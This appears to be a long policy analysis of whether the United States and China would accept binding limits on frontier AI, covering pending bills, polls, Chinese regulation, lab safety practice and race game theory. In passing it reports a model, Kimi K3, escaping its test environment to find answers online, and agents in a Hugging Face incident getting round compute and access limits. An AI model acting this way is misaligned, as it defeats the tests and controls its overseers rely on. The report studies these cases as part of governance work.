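The last row matters most for an international agreement. The SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, require companies to set and keep "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what goes into developing a model, which could include compute. The Center could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that officials could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research. Such a limit would be a ceiling, the fifth of the six forms of restraint. If the United States had a ceiling in domestic law, it could offer to match it with China's.

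The draft would also make developers liable when a model harms outsiders by doing something nobody intended. It would set civil penalties for breaking the rules and allow emergency orders only for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

The bill's schedule is slow, however. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law, which would be July 2028 even if Trump signed it on the first day of the new Congress. In September 2026, Amodei thought a dangerous swarm of agents might be possible within six to twelve months. The July version of the FRONTIER Act set shorter deadlines, giving officials 180 days to write each of its three main sets of rules.

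Hashim and colleagues mention no clause in any of the bills making American limits depend on Chinese ones. Without one, companies would have to comply whatever Beijing did, which is good for safety at home but makes the bills harder to sell to legislators who fear falling behind China. To win their votes, a sponsor could let the regulator relax a capability limit if China rejected an equivalent one.

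### After the midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections and will take over in January. They will then choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a hearing and a vote. All the leading bills have Democratic sponsors, and the party's House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, already favours a slowdown.

But the current Congress ends on 3 January, and its unfinished bills expire with it. Their sponsors will have to reintroduce them, and will still need 60 Senate votes to end debate and either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. A treaty is further away, since Democrats went into the election with 47 senators, counting two independents, and would have needed 20 more to approve one without Republican votes.

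Few Republicans have sponsored the new bills so far. Maloy is the only one sponsoring the SAFE AI Act, and Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version of the bill he once led, though she says they are still talking. Some other Republicans see a political risk in doing nothing. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, argued in Transformer that his party should answer voters' worries with safeguards that still let America move fast.

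The change in control makes a federal law on testing and incident reports considerably more likely. Democrats could attach one to a bill that Trump can't easily veto, such as the annual defence bill, and he has already accepted voluntary versions of both. The change raises the chances of a ceiling on capability less, because Republicans would have to vote for something their president describes as helping China, and the Democrats who want a ceiling would have to refuse to settle for a weaker bill that they could pass.

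### What the polls show

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were "somewhat" or "very" concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. That combined figure may overstate the alarm, because someone who is somewhat concerned might not want costly limits.

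Poll questions are more informative when they mention a tradeoff. In a 2025 Gallup survey of more than 3,000 adults, about 80% preferred keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, to developing AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules. More recently, a poll that Transformer commissioned found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

None of these findings shows how Americans would feel about a slowdown that China refused to join. Gallup didn't mention China in its question, and data security is a much more familiar reason for rules than extinction. A voter can want AI to slow down and still object to losing a lead over China. Opponents of a treaty would campaign mainly on that objection, so polls about a slowdown in general probably overstate support for one that China might evade.

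Public concern about AI also goes well beyond catastrophe. The Associated Press story on Trump's September remarks, carried by ABC11, describes Americans in both parties as alarmed by data centres that use up farmland and water and raise electricity bills. A politician can respond to these concerns by opposing a local data centre, without limiting any AI model.

### Why Washington might sign

Those who expect an agreement can point out that AI company leaders, who have the most to lose from rules, now say they want them. Amodei has asked for legal "speed limits", and Elon Musk and Sam Altman endorsed his first call for a slowdown. In early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". A company that truly wants to slow down has good reason to want the same limit on everyone, including Chinese developers.

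Pressure from outside the industry is broad too. On 16 September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation sent Senate leaders a letter asking for "mandatory, binding, and enforceable" safety standards (ARI, 2026). The letter's co-signers included the conservative Institute for Family Studies as well as Public Citizen and Consumer Reports.

Trump may be the best hope for a deal. He likes personal bargains with strong leaders, has presented "joint guardrails" with Xi Jinping as an achievement, and objects more to the UN than to Beijing. Republican senators who would reject a treaty from a Democrat might accept one from him. Ronald Reagan was a fierce critic of the Soviet Union, and in 1988 the Senate voted 93 to 5 to approve his treaty with the Soviets banning intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Trump could also tell his supporters that a joint ceiling would preserve the lead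 he claims for the United States.

### Why it probably won't

Trump's conduct in May is the best evidence against the hope that the United States would accept binding limits. He thought that even a voluntary order might get in the way of America's lead, and he signed one only after the review was shortened from 90 days to 30. A president who finds a three-month voluntary review too burdensome is unlikely to accept a legal limit that foreign inspectors might have to check. His liking for deals does little to change this, because the AI deals he has made with Xi placed no burden on American companies.

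The companies' support is also narrower than their public statements suggest. In October Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder. Amodei's later request for speed limits goes further, but a bill that a company gives to lawmakers is better evidence of what it will lobby for than an essay by its chief executive. Brockman has been a major donor to Leading the Future, a political fund that campaigned against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Transformer reports that money from the AI industry and its critics will play a far larger part in the 2028 election than it did in the midterms.

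Congress also distrusts China. In the first week of December, members of both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings over allegations that Nvidia chips had reached China through the company Megaspeed. Huang said he had been unaware of any diversion. Senators who believe China evades American chip controls will ask why it would obey a limit on training, and a treaty's supporters would have to persuade some of them.

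The case that the United States would refuse to sign is stronger than the case that it would sign, because it rests mainly on what the administration and Congress have done rather than on what people say they would support. But federal policy has changed after shocks. Trump signed an order on early access less than two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, and he reached a safety accord with the companies within weeks of Coxon's resignation. Both measures were voluntary. A more harmful incident might lead to a mandatory one. Testing before release is the most likely requirement, because bills to mandate it already exist and the companies have promised something similar.

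Before he leaves office in January 2029, Trump is unlikely to sign anything with China that goes beyond an executive agreement on incident warnings, shared tests or human control of weapons. Binding limits on frontier AI would probably require a later president who wanted them, and they would last longer if Congress had already written them into American law.

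## Would China accept binding limits?

China would probably accept shared safety tests and incident warnings well before it accepted a ceiling on frontier AI. Its regulators already control AI services more tightly than American regulators do, and they can introduce new rules much faster. But those rules cover what AI tells people and does for them, and no Chinese law limits how powerful a model a company may train.

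### From binding law to advice

In *AI Policy in China*, Ng sorts the country's AI policy into layers, from binding regulations down to voluntary standards. Ng works at Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise that studies AI safety. The table classifies the main measures in the same way.

| Measure | Who must comply | Tests | Penalty for a breach | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures, 2023 | Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration, if the service could sway public opinion | Fines under other laws, an order to correct, or suspension of the service | Yes |
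| Cybersecurity Law, amended October 2025 | Operators of computer networks | Network security, but not AI models | Fines of up to 10 million yuan | Yes, but its AI article creates no duties for developers |
| Guidelines on AI agents, May 2026 | Mainly government departments, which are to write detailed rules | Testing of agents in sensitive sectors | None of their own, though they foresee product recalls | No |
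| Technical standards | Companies that adopt them, or all companies if a standard is mandatory | Mostly content, data and security | None for most standards | Mostly no |
| Comprehensive AI law | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Not yet passed |

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) matter most in practice. They require providers of services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to assess the services' security and file their algorithms with the regulator. Companies normally do this before launch, and several hundred services have registered.

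The assessment is mostly about content. TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) lists 31 risks for developers to check, from subversion to discrimination and breach of copyright. A model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample of at least 1,000 test questions, and refuse at least 95% of the questions on a separate list of forbidden ones. The document also advises caution about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it sets no test for these abilities.

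The amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. Its new Article 20 promises state support for AI research, training data and computing power. Concordia AI concluded in its newsletter, AI Safety in China, that the article adds no new legal requirements. The amendment did raise the fines for neglecting network security, according to the Library of Congress' *China: Amended Cybersecurity Law Takes Effect* (2026). An ordinary network operator can now be fined up to 2 million yuan (about $286,000) if the neglect has grave consequences, such as a large data leak. Even the 10 million yuan maximum, which applies only to operators of critical infrastructure, is small for a company training frontier models.

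The May 2026 guidelines on agents come closer to addressing the problem of control. As translated in Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents*, they divide an agent's decisions into those only the user may make, those that need the user's permission, and those the agent may make alone. They also call for tools to detect and block an agent's improper behaviour and recover from it. The document is an "implementation opinion", a type of policy paper that directs officials and carries no fines, although the Straits Times describes the call for these tools as a requirement on developers.

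Officials plan stricter rules for AI agents in sensitive fields, including registration, testing and recalls. Companies will mostly assess office and entertainment agents themselves. The guidelines also support the government's goal of 70% adoption of smart devices and agents by 2027, according to Caixin Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Standardize AI Agent Development* (2026).

China had nearly 200 key AI standards by August, according to an industry ministry official cited in Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026). Most Chinese standards are recommendations, marked "GB/T", while mandatory ones are marked "GB". TC260's content tests became a GB/T standard in 2025, but the standard for labelling AI-generated images and text is mandatory. On paper, Chinese law is therefore stricter about labelling AI-generated content than about models that deceive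 their testers.

### The law that officials have promised

A comprehensive AI law could change this. In October 2025, Caixin Global's *China Amends Cybersecurity Law to Add First Ever AI Clause* described plans for a single law as stalled and said Beijing preferred more flexible rules. The government has since revived the idea. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that on 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, an official at the economic planning agency, promised to speed up a "foundational, comprehensive" law, as well as safety standards and ethical rules for the full life cycle of AI.

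The phrase "full life cycle" is important because a system's life cycle includes its training. Some Chinese scholars have already proposed regulating that stage. A model law drafted at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences in 2023 would require a permit to develop or sell any AI on a list of high-risk types.

But Wang gave no deadline, and the national legislature usually considers a bill three times before passing it. The planning agency's main job is economic growth. When its spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised in July to speed up the law, he compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. He listed faster innovation first, according to TMTPost.

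### What Chinese law leaves out

None of the existing measures contains a compute threshold, a power to stop a training run or a mandatory test for loss of control. The 2023 measures exempt companies and institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so a Chinese company could train a model of any size and use it internally to design the next one without registering either. Recursive self-improvement would be most dangerous in this situation. California's SB 53 does cover internal use.

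Since November 2025, China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within four hours, and operators of critical infrastructure to report them within one hour. Beijing would probably learn quickly if an escaped agent damaged a Chinese company's network. The regulator might never learn of an escape that did no damage, much as in California.

These gaps matter less in China than they would in the United States, because Chinese officials don't always wait for a specific law. Xi Jinping could have a training run stopped if he wanted to. In 2021 the government banned profit-making tutoring in core school subjects, which wrecked a huge industry within months. This April it blocked a foreign takeover of Manus, a company that makes AI agents, and ordered the parties to unwind the deal, according to *Standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*.

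But regulators would need to know that the run was dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that authority over AI is split among many Chinese agencies and that those with power lack the skill to evaluate frontier models. China does have technical institutions that could help. The China AI Safety and Development Association, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls the country's self-described counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, began work in February 2025, but it has no power to hold back a model.

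### Safety at the laboratories

Chinese developers have made public promises about catastrophic risk but have been slow to keep them. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined American and European companies in pledging to publish the level of risk at which it would stop developing or releasing a model. Other Chinese companies signed later. In 2025, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* found that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the pledge, though it called compliance elsewhere patchy too. DeepSeek was missing from the second round of a separate set of Chinese commitments.

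The best evidence of serious testing comes from Shanghai AI Lab, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a plan for managing frontier risks, and the lab released the results of its own tests. AI Safety in China reports that CAICT, a research institute under the industry ministry, has since added frontier risks to its safety benchmark. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* notes that CAICT invites companies to register for its tests, so a developer that expects a bad result can choose not to register.

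*Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July. Graylin found that frontier laboratories generally treated safety as a matter of compliance and gave little priority to loss of control. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make this worse, because a laboratory short of computing power will cut its safety tests first. This is plausible, but a laboratory would have a strong incentive to tell an American visitor this even if it were untrue.

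Practice may have improved since then. The autumn headlines in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* include a new safety department at ByteDance, curbs on Kimi's use for cyberattacks, and a staged release of Zhipu's GLM-5.3. These steps are voluntary, like most of those at American companies.

The curbs on Kimi followed an embarrassment for its developer, Moonshot. In August, Frontier Security, an American company, tested Kimi K3's hacking skills in an environment built by the British AI Security Institute. The model got past the environment's restrictions and found the answers online. Frontier Security's chief executive blamed missing safeguards in the model, according to The Straits Times' *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (2026). The institute replied that the testers had set up the environment badly, according to 每日经济新闻's *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？*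 (2026). Both explanations may be right, since a badly set up environment lets a model get out but doesn't make it try. Kimi K3 attacked nobody, so the case was much milder than the break-in at Hugging Face.

However, Moonshot had already published Kimi K3's weights, so it could improve its next release but not the copies on other people's computers. OpenAI, by contrast, could change or withdraw the models behind its own incident.

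### Why open weights are hard to limit later

Publishing weights is state policy as well as a commercial choice. The State Council's *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025) encourage an open-source ecosystem, and Jiang boasted in July that people worldwide had downloaded Chinese models more than 10 billion times. At least seven Chinese developers were releasing highly capable open-weight models by June, according to *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI. Lab leaders told Graylin that the government was not pressing them to stop, although the press was reporting that Beijing might restrict exports of its best models.

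Publishing a model's weights weakens almost every later form of restraint. Users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. The developer can't see how they use it, so may never learn of an incident it would have to report. Publication also makes a compute ceiling harder to enforce. If the ceiling applies to each training run, someone can start from a published model and add capability with a much smaller run. To prevent this, a treaty would have to count the compute already spent on the original model, and inspectors would have to work out which model that was.

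Openness also has safety benefits, because outsiders can examine an open model without its maker's permission. The Straits Times reported that Hugging Face used Zhipu's GLM-5.2 to investigate the July break-in because the more restricted American models were less useful. In July, British and American government testers published a joint study of Kimi K3's hacking ability, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Foreign inspectors would find it much harder to study a secret model in a Chinese data centre.

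Beijing could accept limits and still keep many of these benefits if it required tests before publication and let developers publish only the models that passed. The 2023 measures don't clearly require this, because they regulate services to the public, and a file that others download and run is not obviously a service. A staged release like GLM-5.3's helps, because problems can surface before everyone has a copy.

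### What Chinese people think

Polls show much more enthusiasm for AI in China than in the United States. In a 2024 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI products and services had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Ipsos questioned about 1,000 people in China through an online panel, and warns that they were more urban, educated and affluent than the population. It also asked about AI products in general, so people who answered favorably may still fear superintelligence.

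In April 2023, an earlier Chinese survey by a centre led by Zeng Yi asked more than 500 people about that spring's open letter calling for a six-month halt. About 27% supported the halt, while more than 90% wanted ethical and safety rules for large models used in public services. The respondents weren't a random sample, and they answered before AI agents were common. Still, their answers resemble government policy, which favours rules but not a slowdown.

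Censorship makes all such figures less reliable. In a 2024 study, the political scientists Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick tested whether Chinese respondents hide their opinions. When they asked people directly, more than 90% said they supported the Communist Party. They also gave people lists of statements and asked only how many they agreed with, so that nobody had to reveal a view on any single statement. This method put support between 50% and 70%. Criticising AI is much safer than criticising the Party, but Xi has personally endorsed the technology, and some people may prefer to agree with him. Censorship also limits what people know about AI's dangers.

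Expert opinion is divided, and there is more doubt about loss of control than Zeng's warnings suggest. According to AI Safety in China, a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Geopolitechs reports that many Chinese experts consider American fears overstated, because people can always cut off an agent's computing power, money or access. The events at Hugging Face are good evidence against this view, because OpenAI had imposed limits of this kind and its agents got round them.

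These reports have weaknesses too, since the experts are not a random sample and some may avoid contradicting official policy in front of foreigners. The reports are still useful for predicting what Beijing will do, because officials consult many of the same people.

### Reasons to sign

Beijing's best reason to accept limits is political. The Communist Party fears losing control of information and society, so it has a strong interest in AI that obeys, and it has shown it will ban products it dislikes. New rules forbid companies to offer minors a virtual partner or family member, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. But regulators dropped other requirements that industry would have struggled to meet, so companies can win concessions even in China.

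Xi could also commit China to a treaty more easily than any American president could commit the United States. The national legislature's Standing Committee ratifies important treaties and is very unlikely to reject one he supports. He doesn't need votes from an opposition party, and provincial governments can't sue to block him.

A training ceiling might also hurt China less than the United States. Froman argues in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* that China concentrates less on building the largest models than on putting AI into factories and other parts of the physical economy. Existing models could support much of the growth from this use of AI even if new ones arrived more slowly. Chinese developers are still pursuing superintelligence rather than leaving it to the United States, but Beijing could credibly tell voters, investors and local officials that the economy would keep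 growing under a ceiling.

Chinese calls for coordination are concrete in one area, safety evaluations. Several people in Shanghai told Graylin, without prompting, that they would support an international standard for these evaluations, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. He thinks Beijing would respond better to proposals about hackers and biological weapons than to ones about loss of control. An agreement on hacking and biological weapons could still produce shared tests that evaluators later extend to loss of control.

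### Reasons to refuse

The strongest reason to doubt that China would accept binding limits is that it wants AI to drive its economy and doesn't want to stay behind the United States. A halt today would leave American companies with better models and far more computing power. A common ceiling set somewhat above the current American level would be fairer to China because its companies could catch up before the ceiling restrained them, but the United States would be unlikely to offer one for the same reason. China has refused to negotiate limits on its nuclear weapons while its arsenal is much smaller than America's, and it could take the same view of AI.

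Distrust makes this worse. People told Graylin they were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its agreements. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. This suggests that Beijing would demand concessions in exchange for restraint, and many in Congress would call those concessions a reward for evading American rules.

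Secrecy may be the hardest obstacle to remove. Foreign inspectors would want to see data centres, training records and perhaps unreleased models, some of which may serve the armed forces. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, according to Graylin, so foreigners would be inspecting state property. Chinese regulators can already demand details of a company's data and algorithms, but the 2023 measures require them to keep commercial and state secrets confidential.

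Signing would not guarantee compliance either. *Local detours on a narrow path*, an essay on how AI treaties might fail, describes an imagined scenario in which laboratories and local officials pressure Chinese regulators into overlooking one under-reported training run and then another. Local officials do have incentives to act this way. Graylin reports that Beijing judges regional leaders on jobs, the tax base, innovation and social stability. None of these criteria rewards an official for reporting that the city's most successful company has broken a treaty. Xi's centralised power would let him severely punish an official who hid a violation, but only if he found out and wanted to.

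The case that China would refuse is stronger for ceilings and halts, because it rests on what China funds and forbids today, while much of the case that it would join depends on what Xi could choose to do. The case for joining is stronger for incident warnings and shared tests, since these would place little burden on Chinese companies and officials already have many of the systems they would need. The draft AI law will be the best sign of any change. If it covers training as well as services offered to the public, and lets a regulator stop a dangerous training run, China will have a domestic limit that it could offer to match with an American one.

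## How does rivalry affect the case for holding back?

If either country limited AI by law, the other would match that limit only if it preferred doing so to racing ahead. Many American officials doubt that China would. They reason that the first country to build much more powerful AI will gain a lasting advantage, so the United States should keep going whatever China does. As Trump put it, "whoever wins AI wins". Whether this reasoning holds depends largely on how dangerous the race is, as a simple calculation shows.

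### A worked example

These payoffs are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose the United States and China each decide once, without seeing the other's decision, whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gains 6. If only one races, it gains 10 and the other gets 0. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so it expects 5. Racing also risks a catastrophe, in which case each country gets −100 instead. The probability of catastrophe is q if one country races and 2q if both do.

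A country that races alone therefore has an expected payoff of 10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q, or 10 − 110q. The table gives one country's expected payoff from each outcome, both as a formula and at three levels of risk.

| | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race | Its better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 6 | 10 − 110q | −100q | 5 − 210q | |
| q = 2% | 6 | 7.8 | −2 | 0.8 | Race |
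| q = 4% | 6 | 5.6 | −4 | −3.4 | Copy the other country |
| q = 6% | 6 | 3.4 | −6 | −7.6 | Hold back |

If the other country holds back, racing is better only when 10 − 110q is greater than 6, so q must be below 4/110, or about 3.6%. If the other country races, racing too is better only when 5 − 210q is greater than −100q, so q must be below 5/110, or about 4.5%.

Below 3.6%, racing is always the better choice. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both countries race and end up worse off than if both had held back. From 3.6% to 4.5%, each country holds back only if it expects the other to, which is a trust dilemma. At 4%, for example, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is at least 60% likely to do so. Above 4.5%, holding back is always better, even against a rival that races, because a second racer would double a risk that is already too high.

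The prize is the same in all three cases, and only the risk differs. Nobody knows the true risk, so which game a government is playing depends on what it believes the risk to be. A president who calls extinction a hoax will see a race worth winning. Someone who shares Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% will probably want to stop. If one government believes the risk is 2% and the other believes it is 6%, the first races and the second holds back, even though the second knows its rival is racing. Alarming only one government therefore gives the other an advantage.

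What it would take to stop a country from racing also depends on the risk. If the risk is 4%, convincing evidence that its rival is holding back would be enough. If the risk is 2%, the country would race even if it knew its rival was holding back, and only a penalty worth more than 1.8 would stop it.

Vance fears that losing would mean enslavement to Chinese-controlled AI, which is much worse than a payoff of 0. If losing is worth −20 and each side still has an even chance of winning the race, the upper threshold rises from 4.5% to 13.6%, but the lower one stays at 3.6%. Fear of losing therefore makes trust decisive over a much wider range of risks, but it does not strengthen the case for racing against a rival that holds back.

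### What the example leaves out

The companies that build frontier AI compete with rivals at home as well as abroad. If ten companies share the risk that the example assigns to one country, each adds only a tenth of it, so racing looks safer to each company than to the country as a whole. A government can correct this by limiting all of them at once.

Each side also has information the other lacks. A laboratory may keep its best model secret or exaggerate its progress, so a country can believe it is losing when it is ahead. The two countries start from unequal positions, which affects how much each would risk to win and what each would give up by stopping.

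*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race between AI teams and accounts for unequal positions and private information. Papers on AI races still cite it a decade later. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, and more safety slows it down. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and the winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds a rival winning safely.

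When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity between them, up to a maximum of 1. If it chose a higher level, the follower would gain by skimping on safety to overtake it. With a lead of 0.3 and full enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6.

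More teams can increase the danger too, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. Surprisingly, so does knowing more about rivals' progress. A team that can't see this progress takes more precautions than one that knows exactly how much safety it can sacrifice to win. This is a reason for caution about publishing capability rankings in an unregulated race, but it is a poor argument against inspections, because the teams in this model can't make agreements.

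People behave somewhat as these models predict. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Unsafe development brought faster progress and higher immediate payoffs, but added to a risk that was capped at 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' early choices, their opponents' behaviour and the fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe development, which appetite for risk alone did not explain. The game differs from a real AI race because each player's risk affected only that player. A loss of control over AI could harm the careful country as much as the reckless one, which gives each a stronger reason to restrain the other.

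### Would rational governments race?

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that the payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma under the racers' own assumptions, but disputes those assumptions. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people at most tasks. The paper argues that racing trades safety for speed, that people may overestimate the value of winning, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race. The worked example can't show this last effect because neither country sees the other's move, whereas in reality Beijing can see American data centres being built and respond.

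Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the assumptions behind the case for racing to superintelligence support cooperation instead. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and states put their survival first, they argue, a race increases the danger of war between great powers, of losing control of the AI, and of undermining liberal democracy at home. A state that cares about survival should want to avoid these dangers, so it faces a trust dilemma in which cooperation is in its interest. Their conclusion corresponds to the middle band of the worked example. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could also lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

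A decisive advantage also makes cheating more attractive. If a lone racer in the example gained 20 instead of 10, racing against a restrained rival would be the better choice until q reached 11.7%. The risk of war that Katzke and Futerman describe partly offsets this incentive, because a state that expects its rival to dominate it may attack before the rival finishes. But that risk would deter leaders only if they believed in it, and Trump has shown no sign that he does. The argument is better as advice to governments than as a forecast of what they will do.

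### Sabotage in place of a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang think rivals could restrain each other without any agreement. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) they describe "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear war. If one state starts a project to dominate the others with AI, its rivals can learn of it through spies or hacking. They can then disable it with a cyberattack, recruit insiders, damage the site during its long construction, or threaten something else the state values. Any rival that finds the project intolerable can do this, so no state can expect to finish such a project. The three call this "the default" and suggest that the stalemate might postpone superintelligence.

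The theory works only if rivals can see a dangerous project in time and stop it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) judges that both conditions probably hold while frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but warns that this could change. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that studies AI risk, has proposed changes that the scheme would need to work as deterrence. Recursive self-improvement makes the timing harder, since a project might go from tolerable to decisive within weeks, mostly through advances in software, which satellites can't photograph. Sabotage is also useless against an open-weight model that has already been published.

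Deterrence can also fail violently. A data centre failure is easier to misread than a nuclear launch, because the cause could be an enemy, a rogue agent or a faulty cooling pump. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, and attacks on data centres would add to that danger. The nationalist commentator Hu Xijin already complains about American talk of such strikes. The threat of sabotage may still help by giving governments that fear it a reason to prefer inspections, but it is a dangerous substitute for them.

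### Is China in the same race?

Some writers think the race is partly imagined, because, as Michael Froman argued, China puts more effort into adopting AI than into building the largest models. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge titled a chapter on the rhetoric and reality of the AI race "The most dangerous fiction".

If this view is right, China has less to gain from racing than the United States does. If racing alone were worth 7 to China instead of 10, China would match American restraint at any risk above about 0.9%, and Washington would be racing mainly because it wrongly feared that China would not hold back. That fear could also persuade Beijing that it must build superintelligence first to protect itself, which would make China the rival Washington had feared.

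The view was more convincing in 2024 than it is now. Leading Chinese companies openly pursue superintelligence and models that train themselves, and their products are close behind the American frontier. Some of China's apparent modesty may also be due to a shortage of chips. Still, the evidence shows companies racing, and no public document shows Beijing ordering a rush to superintelligence. A commentary in Lawfare rejects the related claim that regulating AI is too risky for the United States because China won't do the same. China already has rules for AI services, which supports that objection, although the rules don't limit training.

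### The gap in models and chips

By the most recent public measure, China's best model was about three months behind the leading closed models on 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis that puts old and new models on a common scale. For each open-weight model, he found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched its score. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

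The figure rises by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November. Raschka also cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the true lead could be longer. He compares open models with closed ones, which roughly measures the national gap only because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

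Other measures show a somewhat wider gap. Open-weight models trailed by an average of four months in the first part of 2026 on the general index of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put Zhipu's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months on the same skill, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

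The gap in chips is much larger. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI's import data (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia.

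Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimated the computing capacity of a single site in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units in satellite images, worked out how much heat these could remove, and inferred that the four buildings likely to hold AI chips could supply 286 megawatts to their computers. They then used estimates of Huawei's chip sales to infer that the three working buildings held the equivalent of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger is probably one of China's largest AI data centres, but it has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, and would be far smaller even at the top of the range.

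Chinese models can be only months behind American ones, even though China has so few chips, partly because Chinese developers rent American chips in data centres abroad and some buy smuggled ones. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* treats the difference as a likely sign of smuggling, though trade records alone can't prove it. Chinese developers can also learn from American models' answers and published research. However, a benchmark score describes only one copy of a model, and chips determine how many copies a country can run. If AI agents take over AI research, America's larger chip supply could therefore widen the gap between the two countries' models again.

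### Freezes and pauses

A freeze would preserve the American lead in models and chips, so Beijing would be agreeing to stay in second place. Beijing would also have to explain to its own people why it gave up trying to catch up, while Washington could be more patient because it is already ahead.

A pause can also erode the American lead. If only the United States stopped, Chinese developers could catch up in about three months at their present pace. The same would happen under a shared ceiling that only American companies had reached. Chinese progress might slow too, since developers there would have less new American work to copy, but few American politicians would rely on that. A pause that both countries observed could still favour China if it covered training but not chipmaking, because Huawei could use the time to increase its chip production.

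Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work, which is four to eight times the lead Raschka measured. Even if private models double that lead, the United States could not take that much time and stay ahead unless China slowed too. *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, says many American hawks would deny China chips to slow it down and give the United States room to pace itself.

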